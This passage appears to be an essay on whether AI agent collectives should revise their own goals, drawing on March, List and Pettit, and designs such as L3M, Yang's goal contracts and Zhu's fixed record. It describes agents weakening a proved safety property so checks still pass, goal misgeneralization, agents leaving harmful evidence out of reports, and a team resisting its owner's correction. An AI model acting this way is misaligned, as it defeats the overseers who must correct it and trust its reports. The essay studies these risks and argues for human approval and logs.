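A target can stop working even if no one edits it or cheats. Suppose the company chose its limit when 800 of every 1,000 tickets were simple, such as forgotten passwords. A quick answer solves 95% of simple tickets and 40% of difficult ones, so answering every ticket quickly solved 760 + 80 = 840 of them. A year later, the company's website handles most of the simple questions, and only 300 of every 1,000 tickets that reach the agents are simple. Quick answers now solve only 285 + 280 = 565, although the team still meets its limit every time.

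*Self-Aware Recursively Self-Improving Agents for Personal Singularity* (Yang, 2026) proposes AI agents that record how well they do each kind of task. It recommends giving these estimates less weight, or testing them again, after a material change in the model, the tools or the tasks. Goals need the same check after such a change, because they also depend on guesses about conditions.

A system that can't examine its standard may also repeat other people's mistakes. *Reflective Artificial Intelligence* (Lewis and Sarkadi, 2023) discusses a recruiting tool that Amazon trained on past hiring decisions and that discriminated by gender for technical jobs. A human recruiter could have noticed that the pattern conflicted with ordinary norms, but the tool couldn't make that comparison and so couldn't correct itself. Lewis and Sarkadi sketch, but did not test, an agent that could evaluate whether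 a different reward function would better serve its higher goals. Those higher goals still come from outside the agent, as in Simon's chain of means and ends.

James March, who wrote *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* with Cyert, argued in a 1971 essay that people often have no settled higher goal to consult. *The Technology of Foolishness*, a short summary with the same title as the essay, lists three common beliefs that March questioned: that purposes exist before choices, that people must act consistently, and that they should decide by predicting consequences rather than by intuition or tradition.

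March thought that acting is also a way to discover what one wants. Parents already treat children this way. A mother may sign her son up for a swimming club thinking only that he might come to want to race. March thought adults and organizations should sometimes do things "for which they have no good reason". Jacobs and Statler quote him in *Toward a Technology of Foolishness*, a mid-2000s working paper on using play to develop business scenarios. March used "play" to mean relaxing the rules for a while to explore other rules. He added that play has to end, and that people must then either drop what they tried or make it part of how they work.

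March also recommended treating goals as hypotheses and tolerating some hypocrisy. A manager who praises candour but is not candid herself may be trying out a value she hasn't yet learned to live by. Argyris would see this gap between espoused theory and theory-in-use as an obstacle to learning. March's view is more generous but harder to test, because a manager who is about to change and one who never will may behave alike for a long time.

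An AI collective could play in March's sense if its owner exempted 50 tickets a week from the ten-minute limit and let the agents try any aim they could describe. One agent might write to customers a week later to ask what they did with its answer. A search that keeps only changes that raise the score would discard this practice. But the replies might show that many customers want to use the product for something nobody has documented, and helping them do it could become a goal.

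*March and the pursuit of organizational intelligence* (2020), a review of March's career, concludes that organizations need both rational procedures and "sensible foolishness" because their goals are unstable and inconsistent. But March gave no test for telling a better new goal from a worse one, and the advice that "goals merit minimal faith" doesn't include one either.

### Why the agents should not decide alone

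A team that controls its own standard can succeed by lowering it. *L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) describes how this could happen in L3M, Amazon's software for running AI agents. L3M is written in Lean, a programming language that also checks mathematical proofs, and some of its safety checks have been proved to have the properties they should. If an agent changes the code in a way that breaks a proved property, the program will not build unless the agent also rewrites the property to match. For example, an agent could replace "no agent can write outside its own folders" with "no agent can write outside its own folders on weekdays", and every proof would still pass.

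Even an honest change of standard makes progress hard to measure. The support team's success rate rose over eight weeks by the ten-minute standard, but fell slightly by the standard that also required tickets to stay closed. To say whether the team improved, someone needs a reason to prefer one standard, and that reason can't come from the scores.

It may also be unclear who should answer for the change. The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that learning machines create a "responsibility gap", because their makers and users can't fully predict or control what the machines will do. A fixed goal narrows this gap, since the owner chose what the agents were trying to achieve. If the agents chose their own goal and pursuing it harmed customers, the owner could say she never asked for that goal.

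Agents can also be capable and still pursue the wrong goal. Lauro Langosco and colleagues (2022) trained an agent on a video game in which a coin was always at the far end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent skilfully ran past it to the end. Yang cites this research as a reason to require an owner's approval for major changes of goal. But the designers had intended from the start for the agent to get the coin, so the experiment also shows that an agent may not be pursuing the goal that people approved.

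An owner can accept the arguments both for and against revision, since those for it mostly support letting agents investigate a goal and object to it, while those against it support keeping agents from making the final decision.

### Separating proposals from decisions

Several designs from 2026 divide these powers. The table covers two arrangements in L3M, Yang's signed goal contracts, and the organization of agents in Zhu's *Fluid Structure, Rigid Record* (2026).

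| Arrangement | Who proposes a change | Who decides | What the agents cannot change | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared instructions in L3M | An agent that has studied other agents' records | A person | The shared version of the instructions | Amazon built the mechanism but reports no measured gain from it |
| Evaluation criteria in L3M | An agent that is improving the software | Someone other than that agent | The specification and the criteria | A requirement that nobody has tested |
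| Goal contracts | The agent | The agent for small subgoals, the owner for the mission | The safety rules, their permissions and the evaluator | A proposal only |
| Fixed record | The agents that do the work | A reviewing agent, with a second approval for major changes | The log of past decisions | A prototype and small tests |

In L3M, several agents can share a persona, which is a set of text files containing instructions, a personality and lasting memories. One agent can study the records of the agents that use a persona and draft a better version, but only a person can publish it. Each agent may also edit its own copy, and the software builds the agent's instructions from that copy the next time the agent starts. An agent can therefore change its own goals, but it can't give itself new permissions, which limits what it can do to pursue them.

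Changes to L3M's own code need stricter protection, since proving that a change meets a specification is useless if the agent can rewrite the specification. Eisenach and colleagues therefore want someone other than the agent proposing the changes to control the specification and evaluation criteria. This would stop the agent from altering the standards its changes must meet, but an outdated criterion would stay in force until whoever controls it noticed the problem.

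Yang gives agents a little more freedom. A goal contract has five layers: safety rules, a founding mission, the owner's goal, a goal for improvement, and the current task. A lower layer may narrow a higher one but not override it. An agent may adopt a new subgoal by itself if the subgoal fits within the existing goals, needs no new permissions, has a measurable criterion for success and a limit on time or budget, and can be reversed. The support team could therefore decide to halve the number of reopened billing tickets within a month. But if the ten-minute limit is part of the owner's goal, the team would have to ask before dropping it.

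Each version of a goal contract carries a digital signature, which shows who approved the text and that nobody has altered it since. The signature helps with accountability because the owner can't later deny having approved the goal, but it doesn't show that she understood it. Yang also makes the safety rules immutable, which is safe only if they were right to begin with. Another rule forbids agents from treating their own continued operation or influence as goals in themselves. Few human firms would accept that restriction, and even the self-designing firms that Hedberg and colleagues recommended were meant to survive.

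In Zhu's design, the organization can change its teams and methods freely but keeps a permanent record of its decisions. Operators do the work and can write only to a temporary workspace. Supervisors can inspect almost everything and stop a task, but they can't approve a replacement. Reviewers can approve changes, but they see a case only when the software opens it for them.

Suppose an operator proposes dropping the ten-minute limit and submits the results of a trial. A supervisor checks those results against the log, and a reviewer accepts or rejects the proposal. The software, which is not an agent, then adds the decision to the log, where no agent can edit or delete it.

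The log would show when the standard changed and who authorized the change. But the company would also need last year's answers to score them by this year's standard. Zhu points out that a log entry that only identifies a file can't be used to restore the file, so the design keeps finished work in a separate store with its own backup.

Zhu is less clear about who must give the second approval for a major change. In one passage it can come from another reviewer, an automatic check or a person, but elsewhere one of the two approvals must come from a person. The difference matters because, as Zhu acknowledges, reviewers that run on the same model may share blind spots. Zhu does rule out letting agents amend the organization's basic rules entirely by themselves.

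Experiments with L3M give some idea of how much extra work approval might add. On 37 computer tasks, a second model reviewed each command the agent proposed to run in a general-purpose command line. These reviews added about 85% more model calls and 50% more tokens, with no significant effect on the success rate. The two models failed to agree on 2.4% of the reviewed commands, which would then go to a person. A proposal to change a goal is usually harder to judge than a single command, so a person would probably have to review a much larger share of such proposals.

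### How companies change their purpose

Companies already separate proposals from decisions. Suppose a furniture maker's employees think the company should aim to keep furniture in use by repairing it, even if it then sells fewer new pieces. They can gather evidence and argue for the idea, but they can't adopt it. In Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, changing the purpose in a company's charter requires a board resolution and a shareholder vote. But most charters allow any lawful business, so directors can usually change what the company pursues without amending the charter.

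Employees can also put pressure on the board by resigning, going on strike or talking to journalists, so a board that ignores a good proposal may lose the people who made it. Agents normally cannot do any of these things, and an owner can ignore their objections without immediate consequences.

An owner may also receive far more proposals than a board does. If a team of agents submits 40 proposals a week and each takes half an hour to study, the owner needs 20 hours. If she has only two hours, she can study four proposals and has to approve or reject the other 36 unread. She also depends on what the agents tell her, and Argyris found that information changes as it moves up an organization. Reading the logs herself and having someone other than the agents run the trials would help.

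Outside approval protects the approver's interests better than anyone else's. The furniture maker's shareholders may reject the repair plan because new sofas earn more, and the support team's owner may keep the ten-minute limit because longer answers cost money. Customers have no vote in either case. Outside approval stops the agents from lowering the standard to suit themselves, but the owner still can.

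### Does an agent have to be able to revise its goals?

If only the owner can change a collective's goals, one might doubt whether they are the collective's goals at all. Christian List and Philip Pettit's *Group Agency* (2011) is the standard philosophical account of when a group counts as an agent in its own right. On their account, an agent has:

- states that represent how things are;
- states that specify how it wants things to be;
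- the capacity to process both, and to act when the world doesn't match what it wants.

List and Pettit's conditions for agency do not include revising goals. Their first example is a small robot that moves around a table and sets fallen cylinders upright. They count it as a simple agent even though it never considers whether the cylinders should be upright.

A group has to meet the conditions as a group, and its judgments have to be reasonably consistent. Majority voting can make this difficult. Suppose three AI agents must decide whether to refund a customer, and the company's rule is to pay if the charge was wrong and the customer complained in time.

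| | Was the charge wrong? | Was the complaint in time? | Refund? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Agent B | Yes | No | No |
| Agent C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each agent is consistent, but the majority accepts both conditions and rejects the refund that follows from them. The group could avoid this inconsistency by voting only on the two conditions and applying the rule to the results. It would then pay a refund that only one of its members supports. List and Pettit use cases like this to argue that a group's attitudes can differ from those of its members, so it can make sense to treat the group as an agent.

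By these conditions, a support team that only looks for faster ways to close tickets can be an agent, because it tracks open tickets, has a target, and changes its methods when it misses the target.

It is harder to say whether the target is the team's own. One argument that it is comes from the instrumental model of rationality, which the philosopher David Schmidtz describes in *Choosing Ends*. On this model, reason finds the means to a given end. If that is right, no agent chooses its ultimate ends by reasoning, so it would be unfair to demand this of an AI collective. People don't choose to feel hungry or to love their children, but those goals are still theirs.

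The opposing argument is that someone else can replace the team's goal too easily. If the company edited the evaluator to reward slow answers, a team that adjusts only its methods would look for ways to delay. A parent's love for her children doesn't change so easily. In 1971 the philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguished persons, who care which of their desires they act on, from "wantons", who don't. A team that would pursue any score resembles a wanton. But a wanton still has desires and acts on them, so the resemblance is a better reason to deny that the team is a person than to deny that it has goals.

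Schmidtz rejected the instrumental model and thought that people can choose some of their ends rationally. Someone who wants a worthwhile career can settle on medicine and then pursue it for its own sake. An AI collective might do something similar by choosing its own research question after its owner told it to find one worth a year's work and try to answer it.

The disagreement is partly about what makes a goal a collective's own. It could be that the goal guides what the collective does, or that the collective would stand by the goal after examining it. A team that only adjusts its methods can have its own goals in the first sense, but probably not in the second.

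Goals of the second kind may be hard to reconcile with outside approval. Suppose an owner tells her team to stop worrying about customers' problems and care only about speed, and the team keeps trying to solve the problems anyway. That would be good evidence that the goal was the team's own, but it would also mean she couldn't correct the team. Under a contract like Yang's, the agents could object but would have to comply if she overruled them. An observer would then have to look at their objections as well as their actions to learn what they cared about.

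List and Pettit also require that a group face a choice that matters morally, be able to understand and judge the options, and control which one it takes before others can hold it responsible. These conditions don't strictly require the power to revise goals. A support team with a fixed time limit can still choose between a quick honest answer and a quick misleading one, and it could be responsible for that choice if it understood the difference.

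The team could not be responsible for the limit itself if only the owner could change it. But if the agents had evidence that the limit was harming customers and left it out of their reports, they would share responsibility for the limit staying in place. Blaming them would achieve little, because a company can't usefully fine agents, and replacing them might not help if the new agents ran on the same model. The people who approve the goals and decide what the agents must report would still have to answer for the harm.
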